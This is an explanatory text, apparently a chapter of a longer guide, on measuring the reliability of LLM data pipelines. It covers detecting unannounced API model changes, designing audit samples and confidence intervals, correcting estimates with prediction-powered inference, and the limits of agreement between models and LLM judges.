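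Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use the probabilities that some services return with each token. Their method sends a prompt consisting only of the letter "x" and asks for one token of output. The service returns the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Because these fluctuate between identical requests, the method averages them over several requests before and after a possible change. It then calculates

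S = average over all tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|.

For example, if a token's typical probability falls from 50% to 40%, its log probability falls from −0.69 to −0.92, which contributes a difference of about 0.22. To judge whether S is larger than chance would produce, the method randomly shuffles responses between the "before" and "after" groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much.

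To test the method, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by training them further, adding noise or removing weights. They measured performance with the AUC, which is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing would give 0.5. Their method reached 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeating 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for a method that compares longer texts. At GPT-4.1 prices, testing one model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with their method, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer texts.

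They also tracked 189 endpoints from 10 vendors every hour for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint is one model as offered by one vendor. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of tracking. If every endpoint changed independently at that rate, a pipeline that ran for a year would have a 58% chance of at least one change. To avoid false alarms, they counted only cases where S was above 1, meaning that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7 or more.

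The rate of suspected changes varied widely between vendors. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had three in 11.3 endpoint-years, none of them in OpenAI's own service. The other seven vendors, which mainly offered open models, had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, about four times the rate. Anyone can download an open model and keep it unchanged, but buying access to one from a vendor does not guarantee that it will stay the same.

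Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the vendors about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The suspected changes therefore remain unconfirmed. The method also works only where a service returns token probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them.

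### Detecting changes through near-ties

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for detecting model changes from the text of the answers alone. It uses prompts, called border inputs, for which two possible first tokens of the answer are almost exactly tied in probability.

With two candidate tokens, logits z₁ and z₂, and temperature T, the probability of the first token is

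p = 1 / (1 + e^−((z₁ − z₂)/T)).

This is the earlier softmax formula with the temperature added. Dividing by a low temperature magnifies the gap between the logits. The table shows what happens to p when a small change to the model increases the gap by 0.05.

| Gap before the change | p at temperature 1 | p at temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 50.0% → 51.2% | 50.0% → 99.3% |
| 2 | 88.1% → 88.6% | 100% → 100% |

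When two tokens are equally likely, the change makes the model pick one of them almost every time at a low temperature, so a few requests can reveal it. If one token already has a clear lead, the change has no visible effect. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for inputs whose top tokens are tied and falls to zero for all others.

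#### The two stages

In the first stage, the method searches for border inputs by sending many very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature, and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Three attempts would reveal an exact tie between two tokens 75% of the time. Rounding and noise in model services make exact ties fairly common, although in theory they should almost never occur. The method then sends each selected prompt 50 times to record how often each answer appears.

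In the second stage, which the user can repeat as often as needed, the method sends five border inputs three times each and compares the answers with the recorded frequencies. It uses several inputs because an evenly split input has a 25% chance of giving the same answer three times in a row even if nothing has changed. The chance that all five do so is about 0.1%.

In tests on altered versions of nine small models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

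#### Results on live services

The researchers searched for border inputs on 131 live endpoints covering 78 models and 34 vendors. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints with up to 1,000 prompts per endpoint, and on 76% with 2,000. The total rose to 78%, or about 102 endpoints, when they included those that answered only if the model could reason first. They could not test two others because these hid the model's reasoning, and with it the first token.

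The selection favoured cheap endpoints and excluded any with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so the results provide little evidence about the most expensive models. Border inputs for one model were no more likely than other prompts to be border inputs for another, so a user has to repeat the search for each model.

Before this search, Chauvin and colleagues had tested the method for 23 days on a separate group of endpoints. They found border inputs on 53 of 93 candidates and checked those 53 once a day. They counted a change only if the answers had been stable for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition.

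The changelog of the vendor Together AI confirms one of the eight. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different, larger model. Two others involved the same DeepSeek model at two vendors. These may also have been replacements, because Together AI had announced a replacement for that model a few days earlier. The causes of the other five are unknown.

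### A changed model and a worse result

Both methods show that something changed, but not whether performance on a given task got worse. The larger model that replaced Mistral-7B may well extract tank capacities more accurately, even if it writes them in a format that the retailer's parser cannot read. In another case, from the study of token probabilities, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers think this was a superficial change in how the service displayed the tokens, which might not affect a catalogue.

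A fault can also harm a pipeline without triggering either test. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, as in the first weeks of Anthropic's routing fault, the chance that any of 15 test requests does so is only 11%, and one odd answer among 15 would probably not raise an alarm. The tests also use extremely short prompts and check only the first token, so they can miss a fault that affects only long listings or later parts of an answer. A change to a product's system prompt, like the one in Claude Code, would not show up in a test that calls the API directly.

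After an alarm, the retailer can find out how its own task was affected by running 1,000 old listings again and comparing the new tank capacities with the stored ones. Suppose 60 capacities differ. Someone checks these against the listings and finds that the old value was right in 20 cases, the new value in 35 and neither in five. The error rate in the sample has fallen by 1.5 percentage points. The 940 unchanged values don't need checking for this comparison, because any errors they contain are the same in both runs. Some of the 60 differences may be ordinary variation between runs, which the retailer can estimate by running the new version twice.

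## Audit samples: estimating the error rate of a finished batch

The most direct way to estimate how many records in a finished batch are wrong is to check a random sample by hand. This audit sample tests the company's own pipeline on its own data, and it includes errors from any cause, whether a vague prompt, a truncated listing or a faulty server at the vendor.

### Drawing and checking the sample

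The retailer first has to define an error. It must decide whether a reasonable inference such as "plastic" counts as wrong, and whether one wrong attribute makes the whole product wrong. If it decides after seeing the results, it can lower the measured error rate by excusing the mistakes it finds.

It then uses a random number generator to draw products from the list of everything that entered the pipeline, rather than from the output table, which may be missing products whose calls failed. The first 400 rows are not a random sample, because catalogues are often sorted by supplier or date.

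Next, someone reads each listing and writes down the correct values without seeing the model's answers, because a checker who has seen the model's answer of "15 bars" may accept it even if the listing gives that figure for a different machine. The checker also needs the complete listing, not just the text the pipeline selected. Otherwise a tank capacity lost to truncation would look like one the seller never stated.

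Suppose the retailer checks 400 products and finds errors in 8 of them, or 2%. Another sample of 400 would probably contain a different number, so the result needs a confidence interval. The Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share of errors in the sample, n is the number of records checked, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 1.0% to 3.9%, so a million products would include between 10,000 and 39,000 with an error. The table shows how the interval narrows if the share of errors stays at 2%.

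| Products checked | Errors found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 400 | 8 | 1.0% to 3.9% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1.7% to 2.3% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes roughly four times as many checks. The size of the batch hardly matters. Checking 400 products gives almost the same precision for a batch of 100 million as for a batch of 10,000.

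Many textbooks give a simpler 95% interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which works poorly for rare errors. If a sample has no defects, the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the interval contains the true rate. When 0.5% of items are defective, it contains that rate for 94.5% of samples of 591 items but only 79.2% of samples of 592. The drop occurs because about 15% of samples of 592 have exactly one defect, which gives an upper limit of 0.4997%, just below the true rate.

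Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for small samples and suggest a shortcut that gives similar results for samples above 40. At 95% confidence, the shortcut amounts to adding two errors and two correct records to the counts, then using the simple formula. For 8 errors in 400 records, this gives an interval of 1.0% to 4.0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the simple formula for language model tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

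If the retailer finds no errors in a sample of n products, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the batch's error rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a sample of 300, the limit is 1%, because a batch with 1% errors would produce a clean sample only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%). A batch of a million products could still include 10,000 with an error.

These formulas assume that the checks are independent. If errors in the same product have a correlation of 0.5, checking all four values of 100 products gives only as much information as 160 independent checks, not 400. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers. It computes its intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers, so that pairs from the same paper stay together.

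### Sampling some groups more heavily

A simple random sample contains few products from any small group, and such a group can have an unusual error rate. Kang (2025) notes in *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* that a model's silent errors can be linked to the conditions an analyst wants to study. For example, a system that counts cars may fail in bad weather.

Stratified sampling divides the batch into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The retailer can divide its products by category, price, and output class (the kind of answer the pipeline gave). In this example, it checks one attribute, the material.

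| Stratum | Products | Checked | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material given, price up to $500 | 680,000 | 200 | 2 | 1% | 6,800 |
| Material given, price above $500 | 20,000 | 200 | 10 | 5% | 1,000 |
| None found | 300,000 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 18,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 600 | 24 | | 25,800 |

Dividing 24 errors by 600 checks would give 4.0%, which is too high because the sample contains too many products from the two groups with more errors. The retailer has to weight each error rate by the stratum's share of the batch:

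0.68 × 1% + 0.02 × 5% + 0.30 × 6% = 2.6%.

Put another way, each checked product stands for 3,400 products in the first stratum, 100 in the second and 1,500 in the third.

The margin of error for the overall rate is ±1.4 percentage points, slightly worse than the ±1.3 from a simple random sample of 600, but the retailer has checked 200 expensive products instead of about 12. If only the overall rate mattered, the best split would be about 280, 20 and 300 checks, which would reduce the margin to ±1.1. However, the retailer would have to guess the error rates in advance to work out that split.

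A company can't give every small group its own sample. For a retailer with 1,000 product categories, 300 checks in each would add up to 300,000, so the retailer would have to combine similar categories or single out the most important ones.

### Records marked "none found"

An empty field is easy to leave out of an audit because it contains no value to check. In the example, an audit of the returned values alone would give an error rate of 1.1% and miss about 70% of the errors. Gun audited empty results by reading 220 filings with no recorded covenant level, and found 16 missed levels.

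Records that pass an automatic check also need sampling, because the check can miss defects. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for food and drink brands. In 100 test conversations for a Singapore coffee brand, the automatic check flagged nothing, while a full review of the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check could flag a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

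### Weighting errors by cost

An error rate counts a wrong material on a $10 mug the same as one on a $2,000 espresso machine. Suppose a wrong material costs the retailer an average of $2 on cheaper products and $60 on expensive ones, mostly through returns, and that an error in the "none found" group costs $0.50 in lost sales. The errors in the table would then cost a total of $82,600. Expensive products account for 4% of the errors but $60,000 (73%) of the cost.

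That $60,000 estimate is based on 10 errors in 200 checks, so its 95% interval is about $33,000 to $108,000. Extra checks on expensive products would reduce the uncertainty about the total cost more than the same number of checks on other products. For financial transactions, a company can make the chance of being checked proportional to the amount, so that a $10,000 payment is a hundred times as likely to be checked as a $100 payment.

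### Prediction-powered inference

An ordinary audit uses only the checked records, although the model has labelled all of them. Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses both sets of labels. It starts with the model's figure for the whole batch and subtracts the model's average error in the audit sample:

corrected share = model's share in the batch − (model's share in the sample − people's share in the sample).

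Suppose the model flags 12% of a million customer comments as complaints. In a random sample of 1,000 comments, the model flags 11.8% and people flag 9.8%. The model has 30 false positives and 10 false negatives in the sample, so it flags a net 20 too many, or 2.0% of the sample. The corrected estimate of the complaint rate in the full batch is 12.0% − 2.0% = 10.0%.

The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (model − people) / n + variance of the model's labels / N),

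where n is the number of audited comments and N is the size of the batch. The difference between model and people is 1 for 30 comments, −1 for 10 and 0 for the other 960, which gives a variance of 0.0396 and a margin of ±1.2 percentage points. Human labels alone give 9.8% with a margin of ±1.8, and it would take about 2,200 of them to match the smaller margin.

The corrected estimate can be unbiased even if the model is badly biased. But Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the audited and unaudited records come from the same population, which random sampling ensures, and that the model's predictions don't depend on the audited data. The retailer therefore can't use the same 1,000 comments to improve its prompt and then to correct its estimate, because the new prompt would probably do better on those comments than on the rest.

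A poor model can make the corrected estimate less precise than human labels alone. In the earlier example of medical claims, 1,000 checks would give a margin of ±0.62 percentage points from human labels alone and ±1.35 after the correction. The corrected margin is wider because the many false positives add noise.

A tuned version, called PPI++, avoids this by using the model's labels only as far as they help:

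corrected share = people's share in the sample + λ × (model's share in the batch − model's share in the sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a suitable λ its variance is no larger than that of an estimate from human labels alone. The best λ is about 0.16 for the medical claims, with a margin of ±0.57, and about 0.73 for the complaints, with a margin of ±1.1.

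The number of human labels the tuned method can save depends on r, the correlation between the model's labels and people's labels. In a very large batch, the method needs a fraction 1 − r² of the human labels that an ordinary audit needs for the same precision. It would save about 64% of them for the complaints but only 14% for the medical claims. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives sample-size formulas for planning such studies. If the predictions are uninformative, these formulas reduce to the ordinary ones.

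### Correction by sensitivity and specificity

The earlier formula that recovers the true prevalence from the sensitivity and the false-positive rate is called the Rogan–Gladen correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. In the complaints audit, the model flagged 88 of the 98 real complaints, a sensitivity of 89.8%, and 30 of the other 902 comments, a false-positive rate of 3.33%. The corrected estimate is

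(12.0% − 3.33%) / (89.8% − 3.33%) = 10.0%.

All the methods can be compared on the same audit.

| Method | Estimated complaints | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 12.0% | ±0.06 |
| Human labels alone | 9.8% | ±1.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 10.0% | ±1.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.0% | ±1.2 |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 9.9% | ±1.1 |

The first margin is misleading because it leaves out the model's errors. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes/no labels and large samples, the three corrections rank in this order of precision. The gap widens as the model gets worse, because the Rogan–Gladen margin is divided by the model's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate.

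They also tested the methods on real data, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicting which of two chatbots' answers a person had preferred. Each correction used 41 to 49 human choices, which was 10% of a dataset. The 90% intervals for one chatbot's win rate averaged 27–30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35–44 with the original method and 76–96 with Rogan–Gladen. In the worst cases, intervals from the uncorrected labels never contained the true win rate.

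The Rogan–Gladen correction can use a sensitivity and false-positive rate from an earlier audit, provided neither has changed since. Suppose the true complaint rate stays at 10%, but the false-positive rate rises by 2 percentage points, perhaps because customers start using a new slang word. The model would flag 13.8% of comments, and correcting that figure with the old rates would give an estimate of 12.1%.

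*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reused rates can even reverse a comparison. Two models answered biology questions, and other models judged the answers. For the judge Mistral Large, the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's. Using one model's rates to correct both scores could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. Fiedler recommends measuring the rates separately for each model before sharing them across models. The retailer runs the same risk if it measures the rates on comments about one brand and then uses them to compare two brands.

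The correction is also unreliable when the model flags few records. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* uses a false-positive rate of 3.2% and sets the corrected share to zero whenever the measured share is lower than that. The 3.2% comes from 3 errors in 94 pairs, so the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. A measured share of 6% could therefore correspond to a true share of zero or of nearly 6%. In the food-ordering study, a check flagged nothing, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the correction cannot recover the true rate when that happens.

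Differences between groups are harder to correct because the figure for each group is uncertain. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer measured a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two test conditions. The correction reduced it to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a method for audits in which some records are more likely to be checked than others. It also works in regressions, for example to test whether complaints depend on price. Every unaudited record keeps a predicted label, and every audited record gets

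corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / π,

where π is the record's probability of being audited. The prediction comes from a second statistical model, trained on other audited records to predict the human label from the language model's label and any other useful information.

In the simplest case, the prediction is the language model's own label. In the complaints audit, π is 0.001, so each false positive subtracts 1,000 from the total and each false negative adds 1,000:

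120,000 − 30 × 1,000 + 10 × 1,000 = 100,000 complaints, or 10.0%.

This matches prediction-powered inference. In the stratified audit of materials, the multiplier would be 3,400 for a cheaper product and 100 for an expensive one.

The method doesn't require an accurate model, but π must be known and above zero for every record. If the retailer never audits products marked "none found", their π is zero, and the method cannot correct for what the model missed. Every record must also be available when the retailer draws the sample, so an audit of this year's comments can't correct next year's.

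Egami and colleagues tested the method with 100 human labels per dataset and an older model, Flan-UL2. On a misinformation task, the model was 78% accurate, but its uncorrected estimates were off by 9 percentage points, and their 95% intervals contained the true share only 0.6% of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it 96% of the time. The corrected estimates had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for human labels alone. On a hate-speech task where the model was only 36% accurate, the typical error was 3.6 points with the model's labels and 3.7 without them, so they added almost nothing.

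### A test of 21 approaches

In their study of LLM hacking, Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using human labels to avoid wrong statistical conclusions. People labelled random texts, the texts on which the model reported the least confidence, or texts on which a second model predicted errors. The researchers then used the human labels alone, or combined them with the model's labels, with or without a correction. When they used a model's labels, they also compared three choices of model: GPT-4o, one chosen at random, and the one that did best on the human labels.

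The two corrections were design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference. Confidence-driven inference sends people more of the texts the model probably got wrong, accounts for each text's chance of selection, and adjusts how much it relies on the model.

A test at the 5% significance level should report a difference in about 5% of cases where none exists. Tests that mixed human and model labels without a correction did so in 30–38% of such cases. With 100 human labels alone, the false-positive rate was about 10%, and confidence-driven inference brought it down to the intended 5%. Design-based supervised learning also reduced the false-positive rate substantially. However, the corrected analyses missed real differences more often, at a rate up to 60 percentage points higher than the uncorrected mix.

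Using 1,000 human labels alone reduced the overall risk of a wrong conclusion to about 20%, and no other approach offered a better trade-off between false and missed differences. With very few human labels, adding labels from a strong model could reduce the overall risk. The method of selecting texts for human labelling made little difference. Choosing the model that did best on the human labels lowered the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

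A well-tuned correction is guaranteed to be at least as precise as human labels alone only in large samples, so this result need not contradict the theory. In a small sample, the weight given to the model's labels has to be estimated from the same few human labels. The datasets were also small, with at most 10,000 texts, and the human labels could cover up to 70% of a dataset. In a batch of a million comments, 1,000 human labels cover only 0.1%, so the model's labels can add more information. The study also scored only whether each conclusion about significance was right, whereas a retailer estimating its complaint rate cares about the size of the error. Newer models would also improve corrections more if their labels agree better with people's.

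So the tuned correction is still a reasonable choice for estimating a single percentage in a large batch. When a false positive is the main danger, as when a marketing team wants to claim that its campaign reduced complaints, Baumann and colleagues recommend using human labels alone or confidence-driven inference.

### Errors in the human labels

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, but a retailer can't remove difficult products from an audit. In one batch of the food-ordering study, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems. A second round of review, meant to refute them, confirmed 85 and rejected 22 as mistakes by the reviewers or the automatic judge.

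Checkers' mistakes matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose 2% of products are wrong, and checkers overlook 10% of the wrong products and reject 1% of the correct ones. The measured error rate is then about 2.8% (1.8% + 0.98%), and more than a third of the products counted as wrong are correct.

A second person can review the reported errors quickly, since an audit of 400 products would produce only about 11. If this review removes every false report, the measured error rate falls to 1.8%, which is slightly too low because it omits errors in products that the first checker passed. Only about one in 500 of the passed products contains an overlooked error, so finding these errors by rechecking is slow. A faster test is to mix in some listings with known answers and measure how often the checkers get them wrong.

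Corrected estimates also inherit any bias in the human labels. If the labelers miss one in five complaints because of sarcasm, and make no other mistakes, the corrected estimate of 10.0% corresponds to a true rate of 12.5%. In that case, the model's uncorrected estimate of 12.0% is closer to the true rate.

### The cost of auditing rare errors

Human checks cost far more per record than model calls. Kang gives estimates from 2022 of $300,000 to run one query over all of Wikipedia with a commercial model and $320 million to do it with human annotators. At that ratio, checking 1,000 records out of a million would cost about as much as running the model on all of them. If model prices fall and wages don't, the audit becomes a larger share of the total cost.

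The rule of three shows how quickly the work grows when a company wants to confirm a very low error rate. The last column assumes three minutes per check.

| Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong products in a million | Checks needed, all without an error | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 300 | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 150 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 30,000 | 1,500 hours |

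Missed cases of a rare property are especially hard to find. The medical-claims classifier found 9,500 claims but missed 500 among the 941,000 listings it left unflagged. A random sample of 300 unflagged listings would contain no claims about 85% of the time. From that result, the retailer could conclude only that at most 1% of the unflagged listings, or about 9,400, make a claim. It couldn't rule out that the classifier misses half of all claims, although the actual share is 5%. If the retailer checked 3,000 unflagged listings and none made a claim, it could conclude that the classifier finds at least 91% of claims.

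The retailer can find more of the missed claims by sampling heavily where they are likely. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged listings mention words such as "pain" or "sleep", and these contain 400 of the 500 missed claims. Checking 300 of these listings would turn up about six missed claims. The other 921,000 listings still need their own sample, because a claim may use words that nobody thought to search for. Even if 3,000 checks there found no missed claims, there could still be up to about 900.

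## Agreement between models and LLM judges as substitutes for human checking

Human checks are expensive, so companies often let language models check each other. In the usual workflow, several models process the same record, and the pipeline accepts the answer if they agree and sends the record to a person if they don't. In Gun's covenant study, four models agreed on about 89% of filings, so this workflow would have sent about 11% to a person.

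The workflow assumes that the models make their errors independently. Suppose two models each give the wrong answer for 5% of the retailer's million products on a yes/no attribute, such as whether the product needs batteries. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on only 0.25% of products. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives the general formula:

share on which both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

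where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors.

| Correlation | Products sent to a person | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.36 | 60,800 | 19,600 |
| 1 | 0 | 50,000 |

As the correlation rises, the workflow looks better because fewer products need human review, but it accepts more wrong answers.

### Why comparing models cancels a shared error

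Gun splits each model's output into three parts:

output = true value + shared error + model-specific error.

Suppose an espresso machine has a 67 oz tank, but the pipeline selects an outdated passage that gives 60 oz. The shared error is −7. One model copies the 60 correctly, and the other misreads it as 62, a model-specific error of 2. The difference between their outputs is

(67 − 7 + 2) − (67 − 7 + 0) = 2.

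Subtracting one output from the other cancels both the true value and the shared error, leaving only the model-specific error. The difference would also be 2 if the tank really held 60 oz and there were no shared error, so comparing the outputs cannot show whether a shared error exists.

For a yes/no answer, an error flips the answer instead of adding to it. A shared error flips both models' answers, so they still match. Gun proves that a shared error doesn't affect any measure based only on the differences between outputs, including the share of records on which all models agree. It can still change the error rate, the measured prevalence and the results of any later analysis. The proof doesn't show how large the shared error is in a given pipeline.

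More elaborate statistics don't solve the problem. Gun fitted a Dawid–Skene model, a standard method that estimates each labeller's error rate from the pattern of agreement. For filings in which all four models found no covenant level, the estimated probability that the filing stated one was below 0.01%. Based on full readings of a sample, it was about 5%.

### A rule that changed the results but not the agreement

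Gun tested this on the 15,600 filings, for which all four models had read the same selected text. The test kept the models' answers fixed and changed one rule, to count the attached loan contracts as well as the main body of each report. This raised every model's share of filings with a covenant level by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but the share on which any two models disagreed changed by at most 0.3 points.

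The disagreement rate barely changed because the models mostly switched together. For the pair whose disagreement changed most, both models switched from "no level" to "level" in 384 filings. Only one model switched in the other filings, which created a disagreement in 102 and removed one in 54. Only these last two groups affect the disagreement rate, and they partly cancel out.

The same rule, counting the loan contracts, produced the smaller rise in covenant disclosure over time described earlier. In the filings from 2000–2006, it raised each model's figure by about 7 points but increased disagreement between models by only 0.1 to 1.1 points. The four models agreed on the trend under either rule, so their agreement could not show which trend was right.

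Some rules applied to every model's output affect how often the models agree. Each model labelled the type of contract a covenant belonged to, and the pipeline discarded covenants labelled as anything other than debt. Removing this rule lowered disagreement by 1.7 to 2.9 points, because the models had often chosen different labels. But in 56 filings, all four models had labelled debt covenants as something else, and comparing their results would not have revealed those errors.

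### Full readings of 420 filings

The two language models that read the 220 filings described earlier, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, also read 200 others in full.

| Result from the four models | Filings read | Filings with a covenant level |
|---|---|---|
| All found a level | 140 | 138 |
| Models disagreed | 60 | 48 |
| None found a level, loan contract attached | 60 | 11 |
| None found a level, no loan contract attached | 120 | 5 |
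| None found a level, no text selected | 40 | 0 |

When all four models found a level, they were nearly always right. When none did, the readers found a level in 16 of 220 filings (7%), but this sample contained too many filings with loan contracts. Gun estimates that about 5% of filings where no model found a level do state one (95% interval 2.5% to 9.2%), after weighting and including the known errors from the contract-type rule. All four models missed about one in eight of the filings that state a level.

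The 5% estimate depends on what counts as a covenant level. Eight of the 16 missed clauses were of a kind not covered by the prompt's instructions. Counting only the ordinary tests that a borrower must pass at regular dates lowers the estimate to about 1%.

The 5% figure also depends on the readers, which are themselves language models. They gave the same answer for 410 of the 420 filings, and Gun decided the other ten. By the study's own argument, their agreement doesn't prove that they were right. Gun also labelled 40 clauses without seeing the readers' labels. Of the 30 on which the readers had agreed, Gun agreed with them on 24, disagreed on two and was undecided on four. This check covered individual clauses, not whole filings, so it would not reveal a covenant that both readers had overlooked. The true share could therefore be higher than 5%, or lower if the readers accepted clauses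 that don't qualify.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The shared errors in the covenant study came from the pipeline's rules, but models can also share errors of their own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a harder test, the figures were 42% and 13%.

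More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that such results depend on what counts as independent. Two models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question and answer option, most of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. But their method estimates difficulty from the models' own errors. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no correlation, because any question that all of these models got wrong was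 counted as hard. The estimated correlation rose when they added other companies' models. It is therefore not possible to tell from their data how much of the correlation comes from the models and how much from the questions.

The distinction matters to a retailer deciding whether to add a different model, but it doesn't change how many errors the current workflow lets through. If a confusing listing misleads every model in the same way, the pipeline accepts the wrong answer.

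Recent tests mostly confirm that models' errors overlap, though by varying amounts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Numerical errors can overlap too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of 15 small models estimating unknown quantities, after limiting the influence of extreme values.

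The pattern that better models make more similar mistakes has exceptions. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. Because there were only 62 tasks, the 95% interval for the 0.12 is wide, from about −0.13 to 0.36.

Correlations between pairs of models also don't show how often all the models fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice the share predicted from the pairwise correlations, so no vote among these models could score above 94.8%. Some of these shared failures may actually be errors in the answer key or the automatic grading, which would look the same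 in the results.

Using models from different developers may do little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tested this on true/false claims with 15 open models, using simple classifiers trained to read each model's verdict from its internal calculations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

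Making each model more accurate can reduce accepted errors more than choosing models whose errors are less correlated. In the retailer's example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut accepted errors from 19,600 to about 14,900. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate from 5% to 3% would cut them to about 11,400.

### Language models as judges

A company can have one model grade another's answers instead of having several models do the same task. An LLM judge is likely to miss errors that it would make itself. Kim and colleagues simulated this by marking each model's answers against the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers to questions they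 had got wrong.

Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to grade written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. These judges relied on their own knowledge, whereas a judge of catalogue data can check values against the listing, so its bias may be smaller.

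A judge can also be good at one subject and poor at another. Fiedler measured judges by their sensitivity minus their false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 and 0.67 when grading two models' mathematics answers. In biology, it scored 0.53 for one model and 0.18 for the other.

Human labels can correct a judge's average score, for example with the methods in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* or those compared by Chen and colleagues. These methods don't identify which individual records are wrong.

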